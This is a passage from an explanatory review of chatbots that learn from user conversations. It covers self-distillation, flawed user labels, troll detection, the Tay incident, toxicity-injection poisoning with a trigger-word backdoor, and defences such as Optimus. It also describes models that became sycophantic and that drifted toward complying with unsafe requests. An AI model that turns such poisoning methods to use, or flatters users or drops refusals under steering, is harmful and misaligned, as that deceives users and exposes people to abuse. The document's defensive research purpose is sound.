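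Simulated users can also differ from the people they represent. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people compare four models, then had GPT-4o play each person using their profile. GPT-4o ranked the models overall in much the same order as people did. But it picked each person's favourite only 40 per cent of the time when it read that person's conversations, and 32 per cent when it held conversations itself. Guessing would give 25 per cent, and people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time. Simulated users may therefore show which method works better on average, but they are poor evidence that a model has learned what a particular person wants.

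Personalisation may also help less than the simulated results suggest. In the same experiment, people rated a model trained partly on their own past preferences 5.8 points out of 100 higher than the original model, and a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences 4.3 points higher. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on tailoring. Both models had learned from explicit ratings, and training made them more sycophantic. People also found it more acceptable for a system to learn from preferences they had deliberately given than to infer them, for instance from their chat history.

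In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with newer models and simulated users, and the trained models won 84.5 to 89.0 per cent of comparisons with the originals. The researchers then had the model write down its guesses about the user, with a confidence score for each, and revise them as the conversations continued. This improved results in eight of nine comparisons, usually by a few points or less. A person could also read the list to check what the model had inferred, which can be hard with ordinary self-distillation because it leaves only a change in the model's parameters.

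### Does it maximise what the user wants?

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that self-distillation increases a hidden reward r, which stands for how much the user values an answer. They describe the argument as highly stylised. It makes two assumptions:

- The user is more likely to send a message the more rewarding it is to her, so that p(follow-up | context, answer) is proportional to p(follow-up | context) · exp(r).
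- The teacher updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, treating the follow-up message as evidence about which answer came before it.

By the second assumption, the score of a whole answer is log p(follow-up | context, answer) − log p(follow-up | context). Substituting the first and averaging over the messages the user might send gives

average score = r(context, answer) − log Z(context, answer)

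Z, the number that makes the user's probabilities add up to 1, depends on the answer, so a higher score doesn't always mean a higher reward. Suppose a better answer raises the reward of every possible follow-up message by 2. Then r and log Z both rise by 2, and the score stays the same. In this model, the average score measures how much an answer changes what the user is likely to say next, and an annoying answer can change that as much as a helpful one.

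The second assumption fails in the paper's own example. Suppose the model gives long answers half the time, and only those answers lead users to write "I said YES or NO only". By Bayes' rule, conditioning on that complaint would raise the probability of a long answer from one half to 1, so training would reinforce long answers. The real teacher favours short answers instead, because its prompt tells it to use the message as guidance. The method therefore seems to work because language models follow instructions, which is a fact the proof doesn't use.

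The first assumption is also doubtful. People type whatever comes to mind, and those who leave satisfied send no message to learn from. Users can also be mistaken. If a user insists that a correct date is wrong, the teacher may switch to a wrong date, and training would then make the model more likely to give that date to the next person who asks. Even a perfect version of the method would make the model produce more of what users value, which may include flattery.

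### Hostile users and gradual drift

Kleine Buening and colleagues admit that the method can't by itself tell benign signals from hostile ones, and warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over time. If someone objects to a refusal and the teacher then complies, the words of the refusal get low scores, just as the comma did.

The researchers suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt to guide how it interprets feedback. A principle might tell the model to disregard requests to drop its safety rules. If the teacher followed it, a hostile message would barely change the teacher's probabilities, and the model would learn almost nothing from the message. The paper doesn't test this. It would also depend on the teacher recognising the hostile message, which is difficult if a hostile user makes a series of requests that each look harmless.

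Friendly feedback can also make a model less safe. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, trained a version of Qwen3 on 20 harmful requests, all of which it handled safely at first. Simulated users praised its refusals and never pressed it to comply. After each round, the newly trained model became the teacher for the next. On a separate test of 440 unsafe requests, the share it complied with rose from 31 per cent to as much as 55 per cent when it trained on its own answers, and 64 per cent when it trained on the teacher's.

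This probably happens because any extra text slightly changes the first few words of an answer, which largely determine whether the model refuses, and repeated training amplifies the change. Randomly generated harmless requests didn't have this effect, but harmless requests that the researchers specially selected did. Ordinary chat logs contain both harmful and harmless requests, and adding random harmless requests to the harmful ones didn't prevent the problem.

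One result gives some support to adding principles. When the extra text was an instruction not to help with the request, compliance stayed about the same or fell. But a developer couldn't use that instruction for every conversation, because it would teach the model to refuse harmless requests too. Another option is to freeze the teacher or let it change only slowly. In Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiments, this kept training stable, while training eventually broke down when the teacher was always the latest model. They didn't test whether freezing or slowing the teacher also keeps a model safe.

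## Helpers and trolls: finding bad partners in the training data

Some people who talk to a public chatbot are careless, rude or hostile, and a developer who trains on users' messages needs a way to identify these people. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) measured how common poor messages were in BlenderBot 3's public conversations and compared several remedies. Crowdworkers judged 31 per cent of a sample of users' messages to be poor, and 42 per cent of those (about 13 per cent of the whole sample) to be rude or inappropriate.

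In their larger check for BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues found that about a third of the human turns were bad, and recorded why. Only 10.3 per cent of all the turns were inappropriate. Another 10.7 per cent ignored what the bot had just said, and the other bad turns were nonsensical, off topic or repetitive.

The bad messages were concentrated in certain conversations. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the website's safety classifier had flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages, and about a quarter of conversations met this definition. In adversarial conversations, 54.5 per cent of the human turns were bad and 23 per cent were inappropriate, compared with 24.6 and 4.8 per cent in the others. So it may help to look for bad users as well as bad messages. Ju and colleagues call people who take part in good faith "helpers" and everyone else, including people who are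 only lazy, "trolls".

### A benchmark with known trolls

Real logs don't record who is a troll, so it is hard to tell whether a method has correctly identified the trolls. Ju and colleagues therefore built a benchmark called SafetyMix, in which simulated users supply messages and label each one "safe" or "unsafe". Helpers label their messages correctly, while trolls give false labels in various ways. The researchers train a classifier on these labels and measure how often it is wrong on messages whose correct labels are known.

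The messages come from *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019), for which crowdworkers wrote offensive messages in two ways. For the ordinary collection, they wrote anything offensive. For the difficult one, they tried to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe, and earned points in a game when they succeeded. These disguised messages contained few swear words and relied more on figures of speech, such as "snakes hiding in the grass", or on knowledge of the world. SafetyMix has 30,000 messages, half from each collection, and 10% of them are unsafe.

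Ju and colleagues list seven types of user on their project page.

| User | Messages | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helper | Ordinary | Correct |
| Troll | Ordinary | A set share reversed |
| Master troll | Difficult | A set share reversed |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | A set share chosen at random |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and difficult | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and difficult | Always "unsafe" |
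| Gaslight troll | Difficult and unsafe | Always "safe" |

Some of these trolls do much more damage than others. Since 90 per cent of the messages are safe, a troll who always answers "unsafe" is wrong far more often than one who always answers "safe". The gaslight troll is the most cunning, because it chooses messages that a classifier is likely to misjudge and labels them all falsely.

### Checking each label against the others

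Most of the defences start by checking each label against a classifier that has not trained on it. The procedure has five steps.

1. The developer divides the training examples into three parts.
2. She trains a classifier on two parts and has it score the third, then repeats this until every example has a score.
3. She compares each score with the user's label. If a user marked a message "safe" and the classifier gives "safe" a probability of only 0.1, the label looks untrustworthy.
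4. She removes or reverses the least trustworthy labels and trains a new classifier on the result.
5. She uses the new classifier to clean the validation data, which help her decide when to stop training, and then trains the final classifier.

Per-example removal discards the suspect examples, and per-example flipping reverses their labels. Soft bootstrapping keeps every example but trains the classifier towards a blend of the user's label and the classifier's own current prediction. This reduces the influence of labels to which the classifier assigns a low probability.

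These methods judge each example separately, although someone who lied about one message has probably lied about others. Per-user removal calculates the share of a user's labels that the classifier contradicts, and discards all of that user's examples if the share is too high. Several contradicted labels are much stronger evidence of trolling than one. Suppose the classifier contradicts 80 per cent of a troll's labels and 10 per cent of a helper's, and each user has labelled four messages. If the errors are independent, the classifier will contradict at least three of the four labels for 82 per cent of trolls but only 0.4 per cent of helpers.

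The developer can also combine the two approaches, removing suspect users and then suspect examples from the users who remain. Or she can use a soft score, which Ju and colleagues call soft PURR (for "per-user robust removal"). It mixes the trustworthiness of an example with the average for the same user's other examples:

score = α · (trustworthiness of this example) + (1 − α) · (average trustworthiness of the user's other examples)

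The table applies this to an invented helper and an invented troll, with α set to 0.5. Trustworthiness is the probability the classifier assigns to the user's label, and the developer keeps any example that scores at least 0.5.

| User and label | Trustworthiness | Average of the user's others | Soft score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helper, correct | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.83 | keep |
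| Helper, correct | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.82 | keep |
| Helper, correct | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | keep |
| Helper, correct but surprising | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 | keep |
| Troll, correct | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.58 | keep |
| Troll, false but plausible | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.48 | remove |
| Troll, false | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.32 | remove |
| Troll, false | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.32 | remove |

With the same cut-off of 0.5, per-example removal would wrongly discard the helper's surprising label and keep the troll's plausible lie. The soft score avoids both mistakes because it includes each user's record. It also keeps the troll's one honest label, which per-user removal would discard.

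The paper's description of α does not match its formula. In the formula, setting α to 1 gives the per-example method, because the user's other examples then count for nothing, but the text gives the value as 0. The BlenderBot 3 report may explain the discrepancy. Shuster and colleagues describe the score there as an example's own trustworthiness plus α times the sum for the user's other examples, so setting α to 0 does give the per-example method. Because it uses a sum, this version also gives more weight to the record of a user who has labelled many messages.

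### How well the defences worked

The table gives the main results from the same report by Shuster and colleagues. It shows how often the final classifier was wrong when all users were helpers and when half were trolls.

| Defence | Helpers only | Half trolls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4% | 31% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% |
| Per-example flipping | 6% | 23% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% |
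| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% |
| Soft score | 4% | 15% |
| Per-user and per-example removal | 5% | 12% |
| Perfect removal of trolls | 4% | 8% |

The combined method did best, cutting the error rate from 31 to 12 per cent. A developer who knew which users were trolls could have cut it to 8 per cent by removing them all, so the method prevented about four fifths of the avoidable errors. Even that rate was higher than with only helpers, probably because removing the trolls left the classifier with fewer examples.

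Ju and colleagues conclude that methods that consider the user work best, but their table supports this only for methods that also judge individual examples. Removing users alone did worse than removing individual examples. It discards the correct labels of people who lie only some of the time, and keeps all the false labels of anyone just below the threshold for removal.

When there were no trolls, per-user removal raised the error rate by only 2 percentage points and the combined method by only 1, while the soft score didn't raise it at all. A developer who doesn't know how many trolls to expect might therefore reasonably prefer the soft score, although the combined method did better when there were many.

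### When the defence makes things worse

These defences made the classifier less accurate against gaslight trolls. It was wrong 21 per cent of the time with no defence, 28 to 38 per cent with the user-based methods, and 29 to 31 per cent with per-example flipping and removal.

This is probably because the cross-check learns from the trolls as well as the helpers. Helpers in SafetyMix send only ordinary messages, so no one else supplies correct labels for the disguised insults that gaslight trolls send. When the developer trains a classifier on two thirds of the data, it learns from many disguised insults marked "safe", and so treats "safe" as a plausible label for those in the remaining third.

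A classifier trained without any data from trolls would also have trouble with disguised offensive messages. Dinan and colleagues trained one on ordinary offensive messages with correct labels. It scored 88.0 out of 100 at detecting other ordinary offensive messages, but only 41.8 on disguised ones. Such a classifier would often accept a false "safe" label on a disguised insult.

Taking the user into account makes this worse. Pooling a user's labels helps when the classifier's mistakes are independent, because they tend to cancel out. But a gaslight troll sends only the kind of message that the classifier misjudges, so the mistakes don't cancel out and the troll gets a good record.

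Meanwhile, the defence can treat the helpers' correct "unsafe" labels as errors. If everyone sends the same number of messages and a tenth of the helpers' messages are unsafe, there are ten false "safe" labels for every correct "unsafe" one. A classifier trained on this mixture may label an insult safe even when a helper has marked it unsafe. The defence then removes or reverses some of the few labels that could have taught the classifier to recognise insults, which would explain why it is worse than having no defence.

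This explanation doesn't fit every result, though. Per-user removal identified gaslight trolls with a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 63 per cent, so it removed nearly two thirds of the bad data and none of the good. Yet the final classifier was wrong 38 per cent of the time. The paper doesn't explain this. The cause might be false labels left in the validation data, which the developer also has to clean. These could lead her to stop training at the wrong time and keep a poor classifier.

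### Real conversations and real ratings

Ju and colleagues also tried their methods on 527 utterances from conversations with BlenderBot 3. Methods that took account of the user again did better at detection, so their advantage isn't limited to simulated users. But if 31 per cent of the utterances were poor, as in the earlier check, there were only about 160 to find, so a difference of a few percentage points between two methods could easily be due to chance.

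Xu and colleagues later applied per-user removal to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the same website. This raised the accuracy of a reward model trained only on users' ratings from 80.7 to 82.0 per cent. Adding the cleaned ratings to the crowdworkers' labels raised accuracy from 88.8 to 89.2 per cent. Both gains are much smaller than those on SafetyMix.

One likely reason is that most users gave too few ratings to establish a record. Only 19 per cent of conversations contained any, and those averaged about two each. Another is that hostile users mostly rated honestly. Crowdworkers approved of 80.9 per cent of the bot messages that users in adversarial conversations had liked, compared with 91.7 per cent in other conversations. When users had marked a message as off topic, crowdworkers agreed with the two groups about equally often. A developer who discarded all the ratings from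 hostile users would therefore lose many sound ones.

Removing users entirely can also exclude honest people with unusual opinions. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) compares several methods that use unusual answers to identify "spam" annotators, who label carelessly. On subjective questions, most spammers answered much like good annotators, and their answers were often less random than those of honest people. Removing more annotators reduced the variety of opinion without identifying spammers more accurately. Whether a remark is offensive is often subjective, so a developer should probably remove only the few users with the clearest records of bad labels.

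### Why consistent liars can be useful

Ju and colleagues' cross-check is most vulnerable when many trolls agree with each other. In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) suggested a defence that can benefit from this agreement. Several users label each message, and a statistical method called latent class analysis looks for patterns in who agrees with whom. It doesn't use the text of the messages, so it doesn't need a neural network or an expensive graphics processor.

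The method assumes that the messages fall into two groups and estimates how often each user answers "safe" for each group. In Ilagan's illustration, 70 per cent of messages belong to group A and 30 per cent to group B. User 1 answers "safe" for 91 per cent of group A and 14 per cent of group B. User 2 answers "safe" for 35 per cent of group A and 73 per cent of group B. If group A is the safe one, User 1 is a helper and User 2 is a troll.

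The troll's answers are still informative. Suppose User 1 marks a message "safe" and User 2 marks it "unsafe". The probability that the message belongs to group A is

0.7 · 0.91 · 0.65 / (0.7 · 0.91 · 0.65 + 0.3 · 0.14 · 0.27) = 0.97

User 2 usually lies, so an "unsafe" from User 2 is evidence that the message is safe. With User 1's answer alone, the probability that the message is safe would be 0.94. If User 2 had also answered "safe", it would have fallen to 0.88.

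Ilagan tested this with 200 messages and 50 simulated users, five of whom labelled each message. Half or 90 per cent of the users were trolls. "Diligent" trolls reversed 80 or 95 per cent of their labels, while "lazy" trolls replaced the same share with random ones. At the higher setting for both percentages, the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy and always did better than a majority vote if the trolls were diligent, but it was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than the vote if they were lazy.

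This is because labels from a user who is wrong 95 per cent of the time are as informative as labels from one who is right 95 per cent of the time, provided the developer knows which user is which. The lazy trolls in that test were right 52.5 per cent of the time, so their labels contained almost no information. *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (2016) had already noted that completely random annotators are the worst kind for this reason.

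The labels alone can't show which group of messages is safe. If group B were the safe one, User 1 would be the troll and User 2 the helper, but the pattern of answers would be the same. Ilagan assumed that the larger group was safe, reasoning that any decent chatbot produces more safe messages than unsafe ones. If that assumption were wrong for a batch of data, the method would reverse nearly every label.

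The method would also be awkward in practice. Normally only one person sees each bot turn, so a developer would have to show people's conversations to strangers, which raises privacy concerns. It needs five times as many labels as a method that collects one label per message. It also can't estimate the habits of someone who always gives the same answer, so it can't handle SafetyMix's safe, unsafe and gaslight trolls. Ilagan lacked the computing power to compare the method with Ju and colleagues' defences, so it isn't clear which would do better against the trolls that both can handle.

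Later methods learn from liars without needing several people to judge the same thing. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each person a trust value a, which can be negative. Their model estimates how good each of two behaviours is, and the probability that the person prefers X to Y is

σ( a · (value of X − value of Y) )

As in the formula for DPO, σ converts any number into a probability. If X is better than Y by 2, someone with a trust value of 1 chooses X 88 per cent of the time, someone with a value of 0 chooses at random, and someone with a value of −1 chooses X 12 per cent of the time. When the person with the negative value chooses Y, training therefore raises the estimate for X. The method outperformed earlier ones on four simulated robot-control tasks, but nobody has tested it on a chatbot.

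Hosseini and colleagues' method has the same ambiguity as Ilagan's, because reversing every value and every trust score fits the data equally well. They resolve this by assuming that reliable people outnumber hostile ones. Ilagan's method doesn't need that assumption, but it works only for questions where the developer already knows which answer is more common.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, brought a related idea to language models. Their method estimates how reliable each annotator is and how likely each judgement is to be correct, and updates both estimates during training. If the model gives a judgement a probability of p and the annotator's reliability is r, the probability that the judgement is correct is

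p · r / ( p · r + (1 − p)(1 − r) )

If the model gives a judgement a probability of 0.2, the formula gives 0.69 when the annotator is right 90 per cent of the time, and 0.14 when she is right 40 per cent of the time. As with Ju and colleagues' soft score, a surprising judgement can still score highly if the annotator has a good record. On a dataset with 227 real annotators, the method raised a Llama model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent. Those annotators were giving explicit judgements for a research dataset, so the gain probably came mostly from handling carelessness and disagreement rather than trolling.

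### Trolls with a good record

All of these methods are vulnerable to a troll who is usually honest. Suppose a troll labels ordinary messages correctly and lies only about insults to one ethnic group. If the classifier gives one of these false labels a trustworthiness of 0.2, per-example removal with a cut-off of 0.5 will discard it. But if the troll's other labels average 0.9, they raise the soft score to 0.55 and the false label stays in the training data.

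Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, examine raters who are truthful about most things but biased about a few important ones. They argue that if such raters form a majority on the important questions, no way of combining the ratings can expose them. If most users call a certain kind of remark safe and a minority call it unsafe, the ratings would be the same whichever group was lying. Good behaviour on other topics doesn't show which group is lying, since both may be equally reliable there.

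One solution is to check a small random share of cases against the truth and use these audits to learn when to trust each rater. In simulations, this worked even when 80 per cent of the raters were hostile. For a chatbot, an audit would usually mean paying a trusted person to judge the reply, so training would still need some explicit labels.

Audits are also slow to reveal a problem confined to a rare topic. If the developer checks 1 per cent of conversations and that topic comes up in 5 per cent, she will find a relevant case about once in every 2,000 conversations. She could find these cases sooner by auditing more conversations on topics where she expects trouble, but only if she guesses the right topics.

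### False labels and bad messages

SafetyMix and Ilagan's experiments test what happens when users give false labels, not when a chatbot learns to imitate bad messages. In SafetyMix, an insult that its author correctly marks "unsafe" helps teach the classifier what to look for. But a chatbot trained by imitation learns to say the insult itself, so the author can do harm without labelling anything.

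The defences could still help indirectly, because a developer could use the protected classifier to screen human turns before training a chatbot to imitate them. But any insults the classifier missed, most likely disguised ones, would end up in the training data. None of these experiments trained a chatbot on messages screened this way, so they don't show how many missed insults it would take to change what the bot says.

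Cross-checking messages would be harder than cross-checking labels. A label has only two possible values, so a label to which the classifier gives a low probability is likely to be wrong. But a human message can be improbable because it is witty or unusually informative, not only because it is abusive. LIGHT's acting score had the same problem.

Ju and colleagues also did not test repeated cycles of training. In their experiments, the developer cleans the data only once. A deployed system would clean its data and retrain many times, and each round's classifier would learn from the labels kept in the previous round. If one round wrongly removed a group of honest users, the next classifier would learn less from them and might rate them even lower. Trolls could also change their behaviour once they noticed which labels had an effect. Shuster and colleagues planned to use the user-based methods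 to filter BlenderBot 3's future training data, but said that researchers should keep looking for better methods.

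## Tay and later experiments on deliberate corruption

The best-known attempt to corrupt a chatbot through conversation targeted Tay, which Microsoft released in March 2016. Microsoft took Tay offline early on the day after its release, because people had got it to post racist and sexist messages. Researchers often cite Tay as a warning about training chatbots on what the public says to them. But Microsoft never fully disclosed how Tay learned from users, so the incident can't show how much damage such training does. Later experiments with simulated users have tried to measure this damage.

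### What is known about Tay

Microsoft designed Tay to chat playfully with Americans aged 18 to 24. It gained more than 50,000 followers on Twitter and sent over 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* explains that Tay's language came from anonymised public data and material written by comedians. Microsoft promised on its website that "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets".

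Tay would repeat whatever a user told it to, and people used this to make it say hateful things. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that many of Tay's nastiest tweets were copied in this way. But Tay produced some of the others without being told what to say. In an otherwise unremarkable conversation, someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler". Tay also contradicted itself, calling feminism a "cancer" in one tweet and writing "i love feminism now" in another.

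Tay may have learned such remarks from its users, as many people assumed. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) described Tay as an experiment in "real-time machine learning". Microsoft's system might have retrained Tay during the day, or stored users' messages and reused them, as Cleverbot does. But the remarks could also have come from the public data that Tay started with. BlenderBot 3 said offensive things in its first week without having learned anything from its users.

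It isn't clear what kind of learning Microsoft intended. Walker (2016) quotes one of Tay's developers, who told BuzzFeed that talking to Tay made it smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you". This might mean that Tay adapted to each person separately, in which case one user's abuse wouldn't have changed what it said to others. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said it was unclear how much Tay had learned from hateful users. A report in the AI Incident Database says the public doesn't know whether Microsoft built in the ability to repeat phrases or Tay learned it.

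Microsoft's statements don't establish whether Tay learned its inappropriate responses from users. The company first said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". It later blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Microsoft declined to tell NPR how it had written Tay's algorithm, according to WGBH's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016).

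On the Friday, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (Microsoft, 2016). Lee wrote that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, and that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) noted that Lee didn't say what the oversight was. It may have been just the repeat function.

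Lee contrasted Tay with Xiaoice, a similar chatbot that Microsoft had released in China in 2014. Xiaoice had about 40 million users, and its success had made Microsoft wonder whether such a chatbot would do as well in a very different culture. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recalls that some journalists called Xiaoice the "nicer" or "kinder" of the two. The comparison doesn't show that culture made the difference, because the chatbots also had different languages and platforms, and Microsoft may have filtered them differently or used their conversations in different ways.

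Microsoft accidentally brought Tay back online for a short time on 30 March while testing it. Tay got stuck in a loop, posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" to itself several times a second and filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers (Fortune, 2016). Hostile users seem to have played no part this time.

### Measuring the damage

In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) set out to measure what hostile users can do to a chatbot that trains on their messages. They list Tay as an earlier case, but their only source for how it learned is Microsoft's apology.

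Their chatbots learned by imitating human turns, so an attacker needs no access to the model or the training process, only an account.

The researchers simulated all the users because conversations with real people would have cost too much and raised ethical problems. Versions of BlenderBot played the ordinary users, and automated agents played the hostile ones. The two target chatbots were DD-BART, which had 140 million parameters, and a 400-million-parameter version of the original BlenderBot. DD-BART had learned from 13,118 everyday conversations collected from websites for English learners. Roller and colleagues had trained the original BlenderBot on conversations chosen to teach empathy, knowledge and an engaging personality.

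Each chatbot had 24,000 conversations of ten messages. The researchers then retrained it five times, each time on a different random sample of 60,000 of the simulated users' messages. They varied the share of conversations poisoned by hostile agents, which sent only toxic messages in those conversations.

After retraining the chatbot, the researchers used a classifier to count its toxic replies to 1,000 harmless contexts from PersonaChat and 1,000 toxic ones from Reddit. They tried three ways of producing the hostile messages, and the table shows the highest rate of toxic replies that any of them caused.

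| Conversations poisoned | DD-BART, harmless input | BlenderBot, harmless input | DD-BART, toxic input | BlenderBot, toxic input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0.04% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 13.8% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 24.3% | 22.7% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 37.8% | 31.8% |
| 20% | 12.2% | 5.6% | 52.9% | 39.2% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 7.6% | 60.5% | 43.2% |
| 40% | 35.4% | 8.7% | 66.5% | 45.6% |

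The true rates are probably higher. The researchers had tuned the classifier to avoid false alarms, and when tested it found only 66 per cent of toxic messages. If it missed the same share here, DD-BART's true rate would be about 32 per cent rather than 22.

### Why toxic messages get toxic replies so easily

With 1 per cent of conversations poisoned, the chatbots almost never insulted someone who had written something harmless, but DD-BART gave toxic replies to 14 per cent of toxic messages. This is probably because toxic messages are rare in the training data, so the hostile agents supply most of the examples of what comes after one. Once an agent has sent its first insult, that insult is in the context of its next message, and the chatbot learns to produce abuse when the conversation already contains it. Harmless messages are so common that nearly all of them get harmless replies, even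 when a tenth of conversations are poisoned.

Most people who get a toxic reply at low levels of poisoning will therefore have sent something toxic themselves. These replies matter less in a private chat than in a public one, where other people read them, as they did with Tay.

A poisoning rate of 10 per cent is plausible. About a tenth of the human turns in BlenderBot 3's public conversations were inappropriate, even without an organised attack, though the comparison is rough because not all inappropriate messages are toxic. If 3 per cent of replies to harmless messages are toxic, someone who sends 20 harmless messages has a 46 per cent chance of getting at least one toxic reply, assuming the replies are independent.

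Abuse also did more harm when it fitted the conversation. With 30 per cent of conversations poisoned, DD-BART gave toxic replies to harmless messages 1.5 per cent of the time if the insults were picked at random from a dataset, compared with 22 per cent if they were written as replies. Random insults have little to do with the messages before them, so the chatbot learns less about when to use them. This suggests that trolls who paste the same slurs into every chat do less harm than those who hold a hostile conversation.

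Weeks and colleagues also tested a more targeted attack, which taught the chatbot to be abusive only when a chosen word appeared in a message. With 10 per cent of conversations poisoned, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75 per cent of harmless messages containing the word, but to only 1.3 per cent of those without it. A developer testing such a chatbot on ordinary conversation might notice very little. An attacker could target a particular group by choosing a word its members often use.

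### Protection from earlier training

BlenderBot was much less affected than DD-BART when a large share of conversations was poisoned. At 30 per cent, it gave toxic replies to 7.6 per cent of harmless messages, about a third of DD-BART's rate. The researchers suspect that its carefully chosen training data explains the difference. Before the attack, BlenderBot had seen many examples of people responding to ordinary remarks with interest and sympathy, which would have made its behaviour harder to change.

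This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. BlenderBot was also larger, and the researchers retrained it with different settings. Another copy of the same model played its ordinary users, so the harmless part of the new data closely matched what it would have said anyway. The protection was limited. With 10 per cent of conversations poisoned, the two chatbots gave toxic replies to harmless messages almost equally often, and at 30 per cent BlenderBot still gave toxic replies to 43 per cent of toxic messages.

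Developers can also filter the data. The best filter screened both the training messages and the chatbot's replies. It reduced the rate at which DD-BART gave toxic replies to toxic messages from 60.5 to 5.4 per cent, but the rate was 18.2 per cent when attackers adapted their messages to get past such filters.

The researchers did not test a satisfaction classifier, like the one in the self-feeding chatbot, as a defence. They also did not track individual users, so they couldn't test methods that detect trolls by their record. Finally, they retrained each chatbot only once. In practice, an infected chatbot would go back into use and might provoke more abuse, which would then enter the next round of training.

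### Replacing toxic replies instead of removing them

Several of the same researchers later developed Optimus, a three-step defence designed to work even when a filter misses many toxic messages (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026, *Optimus*).

1. A language model that already has safety training reads each training example and judges whether it would be safe to continue the conversation. If not, the system flags the example as toxic.
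2. The system replaces the flagged reply with a harmless one. This can be a stock phrase or a sympathetic reply that a language model writes for that conversation.
3. After ordinary training on the repaired data, the developer uses DPO to train the chatbot to prefer each replacement to the toxic original.

The researchers tested it on several models, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They mixed two kinds of toxic example into harmless conversations. Offensive replies made up 30 per cent of one training set. Subtler faults, such as agreeing with a hateful remark or ignoring signs that someone might harm themselves, made up 10 per cent of another. The table shows how often Llama 2 gave a toxic reply to toxic contexts when the system used its own classifier and wrote a new reply for each conversation.

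| Training | Offensive replies | Subtler faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No poisoned examples | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Poisoned, no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Flagged examples removed | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Flagged replies replaced | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Replaced, then DPO | 1.2% | 3.2% |

Replacing toxic replies worked far better than removing them, which fits the explanation for why toxic input is such a weak point. If the developer deletes the flagged replies, most of the chatbot's remaining examples of how to respond to abuse are toxic ones that the filter missed. Replacements give it different replies to learn for the same situations. Xu and colleagues had similar success with BlenderBot 3x when they paired unsafe conversations with a polite change of subject.

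Llama 2's safety training didn't protect it much. After poisoning, half of its replies to offensive contexts were toxic, compared with 14 per cent for BlenderBot in the same test. So making a model safe in earlier training isn't enough to protect it from poisoning, although the two models were also retrained in different ways.

The most relevant test repeated the 2023 attack on DD-BART, using the hostile messages that had been adapted to get past filters.

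| Defence | Toxic replies to harmless messages | Toxic replies to toxic messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.8% | 54.8% |
| Best filter from 2023 | 1.7% | 18.1% |
| Optimus | 0.02% | 0.6% |

This is a strong result, though the attackers had adapted to the older filters and not to Optimus. Cheruvu and colleagues also tried attacks designed for Optimus, and it withstood most of them. But when attackers with full knowledge of the system interfered with the replacement replies, 17.3 per cent of the chatbot's replies to toxic contexts were still toxic, compared with 50.1 per cent without the defence and 13.1 per cent with no poisoning.

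The paper's claim that Optimus can tolerate an extremely biased classifier seems to hold only when the classifier misses a less common kind of toxicity. In each test, the researchers weakened the classifier so that it caught only 15 per cent of one kind of subtle toxicity. The toxic reply rate was 13.6 per cent for biased opinions and 9.8 per cent for ignored risks, close to or below the level without poisoning. It was 46 per cent for agreement with hateful remarks, the most common kind in the data.

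The defence also has some drawbacks. Training took about twice as long, not counting the time needed to write the replacements. With the defence, Llama 2's perplexity on ordinary conversation rose to 6.2, compared with 5.3 after poisoning without a defence and 4.3 without poisoning, although its replies remained just as coherent on an automatic measure. Nobody has tested Optimus on a chatbot that real people use.

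### Is 1 per cent enough?

With 1 per cent of the training set poisoned, chatbots in the 2023 experiment gave toxic replies to 5 to 14 per cent of toxic messages, but to no more than 0.2 per cent of harmless ones. The targeted attack was also unreliable at that level, with a best average of 7.4 per cent and results that varied widely between trials. In describing the threat, Cheruvu and colleagues cite this experiment and state that poisoning 1 per cent of the training set is sufficient to make a chatbot toxic, but this is true only for toxic input.

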